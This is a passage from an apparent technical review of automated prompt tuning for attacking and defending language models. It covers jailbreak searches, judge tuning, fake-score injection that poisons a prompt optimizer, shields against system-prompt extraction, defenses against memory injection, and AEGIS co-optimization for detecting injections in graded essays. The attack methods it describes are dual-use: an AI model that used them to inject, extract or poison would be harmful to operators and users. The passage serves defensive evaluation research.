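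Their published counts appear to show the opposite. According to the table's labels, Qwen3-8B accepted 237 of the 365 responses as successful attacks, Mistral accepted 223 and GPT-4 accepted 189. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4 disagreed on 60 responses, and Qwen3-8B accepted 54 of those. This reading also fits the sample, which they drew to contain about 70% successes. If the labels are correct, GPT-4 rejected 23% of the responses that Qwen3-8B accepted.

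REPRO's true success rate may not be 77%, because GPT-4 also makes mistakes and a search that continued until GPT-4 accepted might still have succeeded on nearly every request. But people or a judge that the search never used need to check the 100% figure, as Alotaibi and Ahmed themselves recommend. Comparisons with older methods are even less certain because they copied those methods' results from the original papers, which used other judges and often much smaller budgets.

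### Tuning the judge as well

AMIS rewrites the judge's instructions as well as the attacks, whereas REPRO keeps its judge fixed. Koo and colleagues wanted a more informative signal than success or failure, because a long run of failures gives a search little guidance. Their judge scores each response from 1 to 10 using a written template. An inner loop improves the attacks under the current template. An outer loop then shows a model each earlier template, along with a measure of how well its scores agreed with yes-or-no verdicts on the same responses, and prompts the model to write a better one.

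For a response with score $s$ and verdict $y$, the agreement is

$$\alpha = 100\left(1-\frac{|s-s^*(y)|}{9}\right)$$

where $s^*(y)$ is 10 for a success and 1 for a failure. A successful attack with a score of 8 has an agreement of 77.8, and a failed attack with a score of 5.5 has an agreement of 50. The template's overall result is the average over all recorded attempts.

Koo and colleagues treat the verdicts as the truth, but these also come from a language model. Suppose that model mistakes long, evasive answers for harmful ones. A template that gives such answers high scores will agree with its verdicts more often, so the outer loop will favor that template and the inner loop will produce more attacks that draw evasive answers. The reported success rate will also rise, because it is based on verdicts made with the same instructions. Measuring agreement can't reveal an error that both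 judges share. Koo and colleagues also use StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing a response is, and this gives some protection against the problem.

The average can also favor a useless template over a useful one. If 90 of 100 recorded attempts failed, a template that gives every attempt a 1 has an average agreement of 90. A template that gives successes an 8 and failures a 3 separates them perfectly, but its average is only 77.8. The same weakness let a prompt gain accuracy on Web of Lies by ruling out "unknown". Whether this happens in practice depends on how many attempts succeed.

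Tuning the judge during a search also means that scores are no longer on a fixed scale. An attack that scores 8 in a later round may be no stronger than one that scored 6 earlier, because the judge's template has changed. To compare attacks or defenses, a tester would need to rescore all of them with a judge that was not used in the tuning.

The number of attempts also has to be held constant. Koo and colleagues count a request as broken if any of a method's prompts draws a harmful response. The methods they compare produce different numbers of prompts, so this measure favors those that produce more.

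### Attacking the optimizer

An attacker can also target the tuning process. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, compared attacks that control the requests the optimizer learns from with attacks that control the scores.

Zhao and colleagues used TextGrad to tune a system prompt that began as "You are a helpful assistant". GPT-4.1 both followed the prompt and rewrote it. Tuning ran for 50 steps in batches of ten requests, and a separate model scored the responses, normally for helpfulness. All 100 training requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The researchers then measured how often the model complied with 300 other HarmBench requests when given the tuned prompt. Because tuning could stop at any step, they reported the highest rate reached.

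| What the attacker controlled | Score used in tuning | Attack success at the start | Highest rate during tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Requests | Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Requests and scores | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Requests containing fake scores | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
| Requests containing fake scores | Correctness | 8% | 56% |

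Harmful requests alone made the prompt slightly safer when the score measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the optimizer added instructions to put safety first and refuse such requests. When the score measured correctness instead, the same requests made the prompt much less safe. Zhao and colleagues think the helpfulness score also captures some harmlessness, so a refusal can still score well. An operator could therefore weaken a system by choosing the wrong score, without anyone tampering with it.

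Controlling the real scores did far more damage. The optimizer still had instructions to improve helpfulness, but it received scores that measured harm and optimized for those instead. Trace, which works quite differently from TextGrad, reached almost the same attack success rate, 53%. With GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 1% to 24%, so the stronger model started out safer but remained vulnerable.

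In the fake-score attack, the attacker cannot access the scoring system and only writes requests that contain made-up feedback. The optimizer reads requests and scores as one text, so it can treat the made-up feedback as real scores. This is prompt injection aimed at the critic and editor. When 90% of the requests came from a mostly harmless collection, the attack still raised the success rate from 8% to 18%, but some of that increase may have come from the change in requests. The all-harmful run became safer because the optimizer detected the harmful requests, and a mixed batch contains fewer of them. A run on the same mixture without fake scores would separate the two effects.

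Zhao and colleagues propose marking where each request begins and ends, so that the optimizer can tell a user's text from real feedback. This cut the highest attack success rate from 30% to 15% without lowering the average helpfulness score. But the markers are also just text, and they do nothing if someone has corrupted the real scores. For that case, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scores and investigating large differences, but they leave this to future work. They tested the markers against the same fake-score attack as before, so this is a same-attacker test. They ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

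Unlike the mostly random wrong answers that Melcer and colleagues tried, fake scores that always favor harmful responses teach the optimizer a consistent lesson.

An operator who tunes a defensive prompt on live traffic gives attackers a way to influence the tuning. Suppose the staff running the essay grader collect the essays their detector got wrong and feed them to the optimizer each week. Students write those essays, so they write part of the critic's input. If a successful appeal against a flag changes an essay's label to "honest", students can influence the feedback as well. A group could appeal every time the detector flagged one kind of injection, and the optimizer might rewrite the prompt to let that kind through.

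The experiment tuned a general assistant, so its numbers may not carry over to a detector whose score counts missed attacks. The staff can still check labels themselves instead of accepting them from students, test every new prompt on a fixed set of attacks and honest essays that never came from live traffic, and read the new prompt before using it. In this study, the tampering was easy to spot because the prompts contained instructions to minimize refusals or ignore safety rules. A narrow exception in a long detection prompt would be much harder to spot.

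### What an attack search can measure

An attack found by a search and confirmed by a reliable judge proves that the target was vulnerable within that search budget, but the finding may be narrow. REPRO found single prompts that each worked on all 50 AdvBench requests for one of three models, but Alotaibi and Ahmed tested them on the same 50 requests used in the search. Agrawal and colleagues tested their distracting instruction on new problems, which is better evidence that it would work again. A failed search proves less, because a longer or different search might succeed.

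Once the attack success rate reaches 100% on every target, it can't distinguish a weak defense from a fairly good one, but the number of queries still can. In REPRO's logs, all 20 searches against Grok-3-mini ended with the 24 starting attacks. Against GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark, the median was also 24 queries, but the mean was 231 because a few requests took many more. If a tuned defensive prompt raised the typical number of queries from 24 to 1,000, REPRO would still report 100% as long as it kept searching until it succeeded. But the prompt could stop most attacks on a grader that allows each student 80 submissions per assignment.

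These experiments don't show whether tuning can achieve that. REPRO's design includes a trial in which the target has a strict safety prompt, but every reported experiment used the provider's default settings. To measure what a tuned prompt adds, a tester would have to run the same search with and without it, using the same budget and the same independent judge.

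## Defensive prompts tuned against a fixed collection of attacks

In most studies of tuned defensive prompts, researchers collect known attacks, tune the prompt until it blocks most of them, and test it on other existing attacks. They don't run an attack search against the finished prompt. The results are often very good, but their value depends on how much the test attacks differ from the ones used in tuning.

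### A shield for the system prompt

A company may want to keep its system prompt secret because the prompt contains business rules or took a lot of work to write. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal it, an attack called prompt extraction. Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (*PSM*; Jawad and Brunel, 2025) defends against this by adding a short passage, the shield, to the end of the system prompt. A language model writes and improves the shield, so the operator doesn't need access to the protected model's weights.

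The optimizer first needs a measure of leakage. Jawad and Brunel find the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the system prompt and the response, with gaps allowed, and divide its length by the length of the prompt. An attack that recovers 60 tokens of a 100-token prompt scores 0.6. They then combine the scores $\ell_a$ of 50 attacks:

$$L = \frac{1}{10}\ln\sum_{a=1}^{50} e^{10\,\ell_a}$$

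This is a smooth approximation of the highest of the 50 scores, so the shield has to hold against the worst attack in the collection. The minimax objective requires the same, but here the attacker is only a list of 50 texts. The approximation is loose, since $L$ is 0.39 even when nothing leaks. Tuning can stop once $L$ falls below 0.65, which would let one attack recover 64% of the prompt if the other 49 recovered nothing.

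A shield that made the model refuse everything would leak nothing, so the optimizer also needs a measure of usefulness. Jawad and Brunel compare the model's answers to ordinary questions with reference answers from GPT-4o, once with the shield and once without. The usefulness score $U$ is the average ratio of the two similarities, and the optimizer minimizes

$$L + 100\max(0,\ 0.9-U)$$

A shield with a usefulness of 0.88 gets a penalty of 2, which is more than any reduction in leakage could make up for.

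The loop resembles OPRO. GPT-4o-mini writes five shields, receives the ten best so far with their scores, and must identify what the successful ones have in common before writing five more. This repeats for up to ten rounds. The loop does not include a critic that reads the responses that leaked.

Each tuning attack combines a distraction (such as claiming that the conversation so far was a test), a command to repeat the system prompt, and a request to format it, for example as a Python string. Jawad and Brunel tested the shields on four other collections of attacks. The table gives the share of attempts on GPT-5-mini in which a judge model found that the response revealed the prompt's meaning, averaged over 30 system prompts written for realistic applications.

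| Test attacks | No defense | One handwritten line | Tuned shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 polite requests | 54% | 40% | 13% |
| 110 commands to ignore earlier rules | 42% | 31% | 8% |
| 59 varied attacks | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| The same 59, asking for another language | 35% | Not reported | 9% |

On GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the shields let through between 2% and 6% of the attacks in each of the four collections. This is a good result on the new-attack test, although the varied collection includes formatting requests like those used in tuning. The translated attacks are the most informative because the leakage score counts matching words, so a shield could have done well in tuning by preventing only word-for-word copying. A filter that blocks any response containing five consecutive words of the prompt has this weakness. On GPT-4.1-mini, 3% of the varied attacks got past the filter in their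 original form, and 48% did when they asked for the answer in another language. For the shield, the rates were 5% and 6%.

A general rule is well suited to prompt extraction because every attacker wants the same thing, the model's instructions. "Never reveal these instructions" covers all of these attacks if the model obeys it. Attackers who use jailbreaks or injections have many different goals, so no rule that simple covers all of their attacks.

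The averages also understate the danger, since a secret only has to leak once. On GPT-5-mini, 8% of 110 commands is an average of about nine successful extractions per system prompt. The successes may be concentrated in a few of the 30 prompts, but an operator would have to check. Jawad and Brunel report no adaptive test and leave the new-model test to future work. They also warn that a shield may not work against unseen families of attack.

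### A rule for an assistant's memory

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used GEPA, a full language-feedback optimizer, to tune a defensive prompt for assistants that remember facts about a user across conversations. An attacker hides an instruction in a document that causes the assistant to save a false memory, for instance that the user prefers a certain brand. The defense is a passage on when to save memories, placed at the end of the system prompt.

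The critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the attacks that got through, what the assistant had saved, and any genuine requests it had wrongly ignored. Pulipaka and colleagues told the critic to write general rules instead of patches for particular examples, and not to name attacks or copy their wording. Passages longer than 1,200 characters lost points.

Those instructions did not prevent overfitting. In the first stage, GEPA tuned the passage against an early, weak version of the attack, and the best passage handled about 22 of 24 validation cases correctly. That passage handled only 6 of 24 cases in a new validation set with a stronger version of the attack. A second stage of tuning produced a passage that handled all 24. These sets are small, and a stronger attack is harder for any defense, but an operator who stopped after the first stage would have had a badly misleading score.

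The final passage states a general rule, that only a request the user typed can authorize saving a memory. It also contains something close to a patch for the tuning attack, which it describes in some detail as a request, placed at the end of a document, that opens with a phrase such as "Actually, I need to add something". The table shows how often the assistant saved the false memory across 500 pairs of documents and false memories.

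| Model | No defense | Handwritten warning | GEPA's passage | GEPA's passage, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

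GEPA had tuned the passage on Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, so the fourth column tests it both against the same attacker and on new models. The passage does very well on both tests. For the last column, Pulipaka and colleagues repeated their attack search with access to the format of the defended prompt. That search also uses a critic that explains why each attempt failed. The passage still protected three models almost completely, but it failed on Kimi-K2.6, the successor to a model it was tuned on.

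The adaptive attack was not always stronger than the ordinary attack. It did slightly worse against the handwritten warning on GPT-5.4, so the zeros for Claude and Gemini may partly reflect an attack poorly suited to those models. The tuned passage was not always the best defense either. With a handwritten warning and markers around the document, the adaptive attack's success rate was 3.0% on Kimi-K2.6 but 56.4% on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

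### Robust Prompt Optimization

An older defense uses real gradients in place of written criticism. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, tune a suffix of 20 tokens that the operator places after the user's input. For a forbidden request $x$, a jailbreak $A$ and a suffix $d$, the attack loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when a harmful reply is likely, and the safe loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when a refusal is likely. Their objective is

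$$\min_d\ L_{\text{safe}}\bigl(A^*(x), d\bigr), \qquad A^* = \arg\min_{A\in\mathcal A} L_{\text{adv}}\bigl(A(x), d\bigr)$$

The attacker picks the jailbreak from the set $\mathcal A$ that is most likely to work against the current suffix, and the defender changes the suffix to make a refusal more likely under that jailbreak. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Every 50 steps, it tries three jailbreaks on 25 forbidden requests and applies the one with the lowest attack loss. One jailbreak is handwritten, one comes from PAIR, and one comes from GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of odd tokens that breaks a model. PAIR and GCG generate new attacks with the current suffix in place.
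2. At every step, it uses the gradient of the safe loss to estimate the effect of replacing each token in the suffix. It draws 64 replacements at random from the most promising ones, measures the loss exactly for each, and keeps the best.

The exact measurement is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a token's vector, and replacing the token is a large change. Computing the gradient also requires the model's weights, so Zhou and colleagues tuned the suffix on Llama-2-7B and then used it unchanged on other models, including GPT-4.

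Their best-known results come from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 forbidden requests. PAIR's success rate fell from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 4% to 0% on Llama-2-7B, where the drop represents only four requests. Both are same-attacker results, because PAIR was one of the tuning attacks. On Vicuna, an older model with little safety training, the suffix only reduced the success rate of another tuning attack, the handwritten jailbreak, from 79% to 70%.

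Zhou and colleagues also tested the suffix with six attack methods on HarmBench, and four of these were absent from tuning. Averaging their results separately for the two groups gives:

| Model | GCG and PAIR, used in tuning | Four methods absent from tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 58% → 25% | 43% → 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% → 6% | 4% → 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% → 19% | 21% → 18% |
| GPT-4 | 28% → 20% | 15% → 13% |

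The suffix helps much less against new methods, and on GPT-4 it makes little difference. One of the four methods, TAP, is also closely related to PAIR. Even PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2% on this benchmark, compared with a drop from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench. The model and the suffix were the same, so the 6% result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues tested adaptive PAIR and GCG attacks on Llama-2 with the defensive suffix in place, and the success rate stayed at 0%. In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached 92% with an adaptive GCG attack on the same model and defense. They measured only 55% for ordinary GCG with no defense, so differences in how the two teams ran the attack probably explain part of the gap between 0% and 92%. Nasr and colleagues later broke the suffix as well.

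### What the guarantees assume

Zhou and colleagues present theorems to show that their method improves robustness even on unseen requests and attacks. The first concerns new requests. Let $\hat G$ be the average reduction in attack success on $n$ tuning requests and $G$ the average reduction on all requests from the same source. (They write sums, but the result needs averages.) Their lemma uses Hoeffding's bound for a single prompt chosen in advance. For 25 requests at 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 0.24. But the algorithm chose the suffix using those same 25 requests, so the counting bound applies instead. For a 20-token suffix and Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, that bound gives a margin of about 2.05, which is uninformative. The lemma would be valid if the finished suffix were tested on 25 fresh requests.

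The guarantee against an unknown attacker has a more serious problem, because Zhou and colleagues' definition of the benefit doesn't include the defended model's refusal rate under the new attack. It takes the defended model's rate under the tuning attack and subtracts the undefended model's rate under the new one. Suppose the suffix raises refusals under the tuning attack from 60% to 90%, and the undefended model refuses 20% of requests under a new attack. The definition gives a benefit of 70 points against the new attack, even if the suffix does nothing against it.

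The definition therefore assumes the generalization that the theorem is supposed to establish. It also leads to a strange final bound. If $\tau$ is the tuning attacker, $\zeta$ the unknown one and $p$ the probability that $\zeta$ is stronger on a given request, the theorem gives

$$G(\zeta) \geq \hat G(\tau) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} + np$$

In the formula, a stronger attacker makes $p$ larger, which increases the guaranteed protection. With 25 requests and $p = 0.5$, the last term alone is 12.5. Zhou and colleagues instead write that the defense may degrade against a stronger attacker. That conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the formula, and the evidence for the suffix has to come from the experiments.

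### Readable text without a readable rule

The suffix from Robust Prompt Optimization is a string of odd tokens, so people can't tell what it forbids by reading it. Xiong and colleagues designed Defensive Prompt Patch to be readable. They start from a handwritten sentence, have a language model rewrite it, and improve the versions by genetic search, which combines and mutates the best ones. Versions score higher when the model refuses forbidden requests and answers harmless ones normally.

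With the patch, the average success rate of six existing attack methods fell from 51.5% to 3.8% on Llama-2 and from 98.5% to 2.0% on Mistral-7B. When the attacks could adapt to the patch, the averages were 15.9% on Llama-2 and 46.9% on Mistral-7B, over a slightly different set of methods. PAIR's success rate on Mistral-7B rose from 4% to 84%.

The winning patch for Llama-2 was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." It is readable but does not mention safety. The one for Mistral told the model to begin with "I'm sorry" if the question was about defective components. An operator who reads a tuned prompt may still not know why it works or when it will stop working. The numerical approach has since become even less readable. The method in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) generates a new set of defensive vectors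 for each input and inserts them between the model's layers.

### Moving a defense to another model

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, ran a much larger test on new models. Their defense is a single example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's message. They collected 220 such examples from the responses of models that rarely comply with attacks. For each of 23 development models, they tried all 220 on 99 attacks and kept the one that worked best. They then tested the selected examples on other models with 550 attacks from the same benchmark. Thirty attacks appeared in both sets, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

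This procedure selects prompts from a fixed pool without writing criticism, so it can't overfit by adding clauses. The counting bound for a choice among 220 prompts on 99 attacks is about 0.21, far tighter than the bound for a free search over 20 tokens. The procedure isolates whether the best defense for one model is also good for another.

A defensive prompt tuned on one model often worked no better on another than an untuned prompt. For 30 target models, Helm and colleagues compared the winning prompt from a random development model, the winning prompt from a model by the same provider as the target, and refusal examples picked at random. They found no significant difference among the three when they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, winning prompts from random models did slightly better than random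 examples.

Choosing a development model that behaves like the target worked better than choosing one from the same provider. Helm and colleagues converted each model's responses to the same questions into vectors and treated models with similar vectors as neighbors. The defensive prompt that won on the target's nearest neighbor reduced the attack success rate by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for one that won on a model from the same provider. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advantage shrank to 0.9 points. On the 15 targets tested with every winning prompt, a single refusal example from the pool matched or slightly outperformed this matching procedure.

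AlcaTRAz, from Reš and colleagues, applies the same rule to every model. It inserts punctuation at certain relative positions in the user's text, on the theory that jailbreaks depend on exact wording more than ordinary questions do. A genetic search chose the positions and characters using ten forbidden requests, each in plain form and in 22 jailbreaks. On 1,120 other requests and 33 models, the share of attacks that drew a nearly complete harmful answer fell from 50% to 27%.

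The tuning set included all 22 kinds of jailbreak, so this is a same-attacker test. The rule did worst against an attack built by random search, which still had a median harm score of 8 out of 10. Reš and colleagues do not claim that the rule is robust against an attacker who knows it, and they point out that such an attacker would probably use this type of attack. They did not compare their learned positions with random ones, so tuning may explain little of the rule's effect.

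### Are fixed tests good enough?

The table sets these defenses against the four tests.

| Defense | Same-attacker test | New-attack test | Adaptive test | New-model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sensitivity Minimization | Not reported | Mostly passed | Omitted | Omitted |
| GEPA's memory passage | Passed | Omitted | Mixed, 0% to 64.6% | Passed against the fixed attack |
| Robust Prompt Optimization | Mostly passed | Small gains | Passed its own, failed Xiong's | Mixed |
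| Defensive Prompt Patch | Not reported | Passed | 15.9% and 46.9% | Separate patch for each model |
| Selected refusal example | Partly passed | Omitted | Omitted | Best between similar models |
| AlcaTRAz | Partly passed | Omitted | Omitted | Partly passed |

Defensive Prompt Patch counts as passing on new attacks because its tuning set contained plain forbidden requests, not finished jailbreaks. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) has a cleaner design. It uses three attack methods to build a defense for AI search engines against web pages written to manipulate their answers, then tests the defense on four other methods. The defense did about as well against two of the new methods as against the original three, but results for the other two varied more.

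The best argument for tuning on known attacks is that most real attackers reuse them. Few users will run an optimizer when they can copy a jailbreak from a sharing site, which is where Zhou and colleagues got their handwritten one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks are copies, and a tuned prompt stops 95% of the copies and none of the rest. Then 145 attacks get through instead of 1,000. That would be good enough for the university running the essay grader, but not for a bank whose assistant can transfer money. The argument is plausible, but none of these studies measures how often real attackers reuse attacks.

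Even then, the benefit has to outweigh the harm to honest users. Under their own best refusal example, Helm and colleagues' development models answered 41% of harmless requests, down from 73%. The example reduced harmful answers to new attacks by about as much, so it mostly made models refuse more of everything. Defensive Prompt Patch lowered the share of Mistral's answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's from 90% to 75%, but it did not lower Llama-2's. Robust Prompt Optimization lowered GPT-3.5's conversation score from 8.32 to 7.81 out of 10, and models sometimes mentioned its suffix in their replies.

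Other defenses interfere much less with ordinary use. AlcaTRAz lowered the average score on ordinary questions from 8.62 to 8.35. Prompt Sensitivity Minimization kept usefulness at or above 99.7% of its original level, though this was the same measure the optimizer had to satisfy. With GEPA's passage, assistants saved a memory in at least 69 of 70 cases when a user directly asked them to.

But these small side effects were measured on easy cases. The Quora questions are short and factual, and none of the 70 memory requests had a document attached. A defense is more likely to fail on a harmless input that resembles an attack, such as an honest essay about how students trick AI graders. Reš and colleagues mention XSTest and OR-Bench, two benchmarks that test for this kind of unnecessary refusal, but did not run them.

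## Experiments that improve attack and defense prompts in turns

Tuning a defensive prompt on a fixed set of attacks brings little further improvement once the prompt blocks most of them. Co-optimization supplies new attacks by alternating between two optimizers. One improves an attack against the current defensive prompt, and the other improves the prompt against the new attack. A prompt that blocks only one kind of attack should then fail in the next round, because the attacker will have switched to another kind.

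AEGIS, the injection detector of Liu and colleagues, is the most direct test of this idea for prompts. Its attack and defense prompts are both ordinary, readable text, and students wrote the attacks in the final test.

### The AEGIS loop

Each side starts with four categories of prompt. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini is the only language model in the system. One round goes like this:

1. The attacker's optimizer adds candidate injections to the training articles and tries them against the grader and the current best detection prompt. It criticizes and rewrites the injections over eight steps, keeps a pool of the strongest, and picks a winner on separate validation articles.
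2. The defender's optimizer holds the winning injection fixed and improves the detection prompt in the same way.
3. The attacker starts the next round against the new detection prompt.

Liu and colleagues improved attack and defense prompts in turns for eight rounds. They took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another learns to spot them.

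A good injection has to raise the mark as well as get past the detector. If an article gets the mark $S_{\text{clean}}$ without the injection and $S_{\text{attacked}}$ with it, and the top mark is $S_{\max}$, the relative gain is

$$\Delta = \frac{S_{\text{attacked}} - S_{\text{clean}}}{S_{\max} - S_{\text{clean}}}$$

or zero if the clean article already has the top mark. On a ten-point scale, a rise from 8 to 9 counts as 0.5 and a rise from 1 to 2 as only 0.11, because marks near the top are harder to gain. Let $E$ be the share of attacked articles that get past the detector. The attack score is

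$$S_{\text{attack}} = w_E\,E^{\,p_E} + w_\Delta\,\Delta^{\,p_\Delta}$$

and the defense score combines the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR) in the same form:

$$S_{\text{defense}} = w_{+}\,\mathrm{TPR}^{\,p_+} + w_{-}\,\mathrm{TNR}^{\,p_-}$$

With a power above 1, an improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the score more than one from 0.1 to 0.2. By default, all weights are 0.5 and all powers are 1, so both scores are plain averages.

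Because the attack score adds its two parts, an injection that has no effect on the mark can still get half the points by going undetected. Against a human-written detection prompt, the earliest AEGIS attacks escaped detection 97% of the time but closed only 1% of the gap to the top mark, for a score of 0.49. Multiplying the two parts would have given 0.01. Later attacks both escaped detection and raised the mark, so this drawback did not stop the search.

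The optimizer is ProTeGi with two additions. It produces separate criticism for each measure, so the defender's critic writes one set of notes about missed attacks and another about false alarms. These problems usually call for opposite changes, and a single note covering both could easily be too vague to act on. When Liu and colleagues limited each side to one kind of criticism, the defense's final performance fell by over 10%.

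The other addition is a memory of recent criticism. The critic receives its earlier notes and has to suggest something different, so it doesn't repeat its advice when it reads the same prompt again. Without this memory, the detector improved more slowly and its true positive rate was about 5% lower.

### Results on real student attacks

GPT wrote 50 clean articles for the tuning, 40 for training and only 10 for validation, so luck probably influenced which prompts won.

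The final test is much better because it uses new attacks, which students wrote independently of the AEGIS attacker. It includes 143 student essays with injections and 100 clean ones, all from the National Taiwan University course. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (the share of honest essays wrongly flagged).

| Detector | True positive rate | True negative rate | Difference |
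|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, which flags improbable text | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Llama Guard | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Human-written prompt | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| AEGIS before tuning | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| AEGIS after 1 round | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| AEGIS after 4 rounds | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| AEGIS after 8 rounds | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Compared with the human-written prompt, the final AEGIS prompt catches about 29 more of the 143 attacks and wrongly flags two more of the 100 honest essays. (One of the paper's tables puts the final true negative rate at 0.88, which would make it three.)

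The prompt might simply be more likely to flag any essay. The last column is a rough check on this, because a detector that flags essays at random scores zero there however many it flags. If the staff kept the human-written prompt and also flagged some of the remaining essays at random until they caught 84% of attacks, they would flag about 60% of the honest students.

That comparison overstates AEGIS's advantage, because a stricter detector would flag the next most suspicious essays, not random ones. In a standard signal-detection model, suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread among honest essays and among attacks. Under this model, a human-written prompt strict enough to flag 11% of honest essays would catch 68% of attacks. AEGIS caught 84%, so most of its advantage comes from better separating attacks from honest essays.

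The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the human-written prompt. Liu and colleagues say the 143 attacks had earned full marks and escaped the defense, and they adapted the human-written prompt from one in the same course. If that defense was an earlier version of the human-written prompt, the test set leaves out the attacks it was good at catching.

Even with the improved prompt, most flags are false alarms when cheating is rare. If 1% of essays contain an injection, about 7% of flags are correct with either prompt. If 44% of essays do, about 86% of the AEGIS flags are correct.

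### How the detection prompt changed

In the run whose prompts Liu and colleagues print, the first version of the defense prompt failed because it targeted off-topic passages, and an injection about marks is on topic for a grader.

By the fourth round, the prompt told the model to look for any open or implied instruction that could influence the grading, including conditional and positively worded ones. It also told the model to report an injection whenever it was uncertain about the intent. This version already caught 77% of the student attacks and let through 90% of honest essays, compared with 85% and 89% for the final version.

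The rule about doubt was already in the round-four prompt, so it can't account for the later gain. Deleting that sentence from the final prompt and rerunning the test would show how much it contributed to the earlier gain.

Between the fourth and eighth rounds, the prompt gained a longer list of manipulations and an instruction to treat the text before and after the essay as one whole. That instruction suits the way this grader arranges its input and might be useless in another system. The prompt grew from 50 words before tuning to about 110, without becoming a catalog of old attacks.

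But essay grading, like prompt extraction, suits general rules because every attacker has the same goal, which in grading is a better mark. AEGIS does not test systems such as email assistants, where attackers' goals vary.

### Moving the prompt to another model

The final prompt caught 98% of attacks on Gemini-2.5-flash, 39% on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 15% on GPT-4.1-nano. Much of the Gemini-2.5-flash result is due to the model itself, which caught 62% with the untuned prompt.

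Liu and colleagues also ran the whole loop separately on several models. The results after four rounds suggest that the low scores have a cause other than weak models being unable to apply a subtle rule. Each cell gives the share of attacks caught, then the share of honest essays let through.

| Model using the prompt | Prompt tuned on GPT-4.1-mini | Prompt tuned on the same model |
|---|---|---|
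| GPT-4.1-nano | 7%, 100% | 34%, 94% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 21%, 100% | 89%, 81% |

Gemini-2.5-flash-lite can clearly spot these injections when the prompt suits it. Some of the improvement comes from flagging more essays of every kind, since its false alarms rose from 0 to 19%, but that increase is far too small to explain the 68-point rise in attacks caught. So the prompt tuned on GPT-4.1-mini must depend partly on how that model responds to it. GPT-4.1-nano seems to be limited both by an unsuitable prompt and by its own ability to spot injections, because even the prompt tuned on it caught only a third of the attacks.

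Operators who switch models would do better to rerun the tuning than to copy the prompt. They should also check the false alarm rate on the new model, because it can change a lot from round to round. On one Gemini model, the transferred prompts let through 87% of honest essays after the first round, 51% after the second and 92% after the eighth.

### Does taking turns help?

Liu and colleagues tested this by tuning a defender against a static set of attacks. It overfitted, failed to generalize to new attacks, and ended with a lower true positive rate than the defender tuned against an improving attacker. The true negative rate stayed around 0.9 in both cases. This is the best direct evidence that co-optimization makes a defensive prompt more general. A likely reason is that a defender soon has little left to learn from a fixed set of attacks. In *CoDeL* (2026), which tests a related defense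 for AI agents, the success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and then barely changed.

The later AEGIS rounds still made a fairly modest contribution. The difference between the two error measures rose from 0.07 to 0.73, and about four-fifths of that gain came in the first round, when the defender had faced only one winning injection. The other seven rounds added 0.14, which is useful to an operator, but much of the total improvement came from replacing a very poor first prompt.

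A more serious gap is that nobody measured how well the final detector stops the final attacker. Liu and colleagues scored the evolved attacks against the human-written prompt. The attacks escaped detection every time and always reached the top mark from round six on. That prompt caught 64% of the student attacks, so the evolved attacks are much harder to catch, at least for that prompt. A detector that catches 84% of the student attacks might do far worse on the evolved ones. The defender also moved last in the eighth round, and no new attacker then tried to beat it, so AEGIS has not been tested against an adaptive attacker.

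In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured each new wave of attacks against the updated defense. Their defender writes rules for a filter in front of a small, weakly protected chatbot. In each round, an attacker gets up to 30 attempts at each harmful request, and the defender then writes new rules that generalize from the successful attempts. The share of requests on which the attacker failed rose from 0% to 45% over four rounds. On the rest, it needed 11.1 attempts on average to succeed, up from 1.5 at the start. False alarms stayed low, and later filters did better against attacks from earlier rounds, so new rules did not undo old ones.

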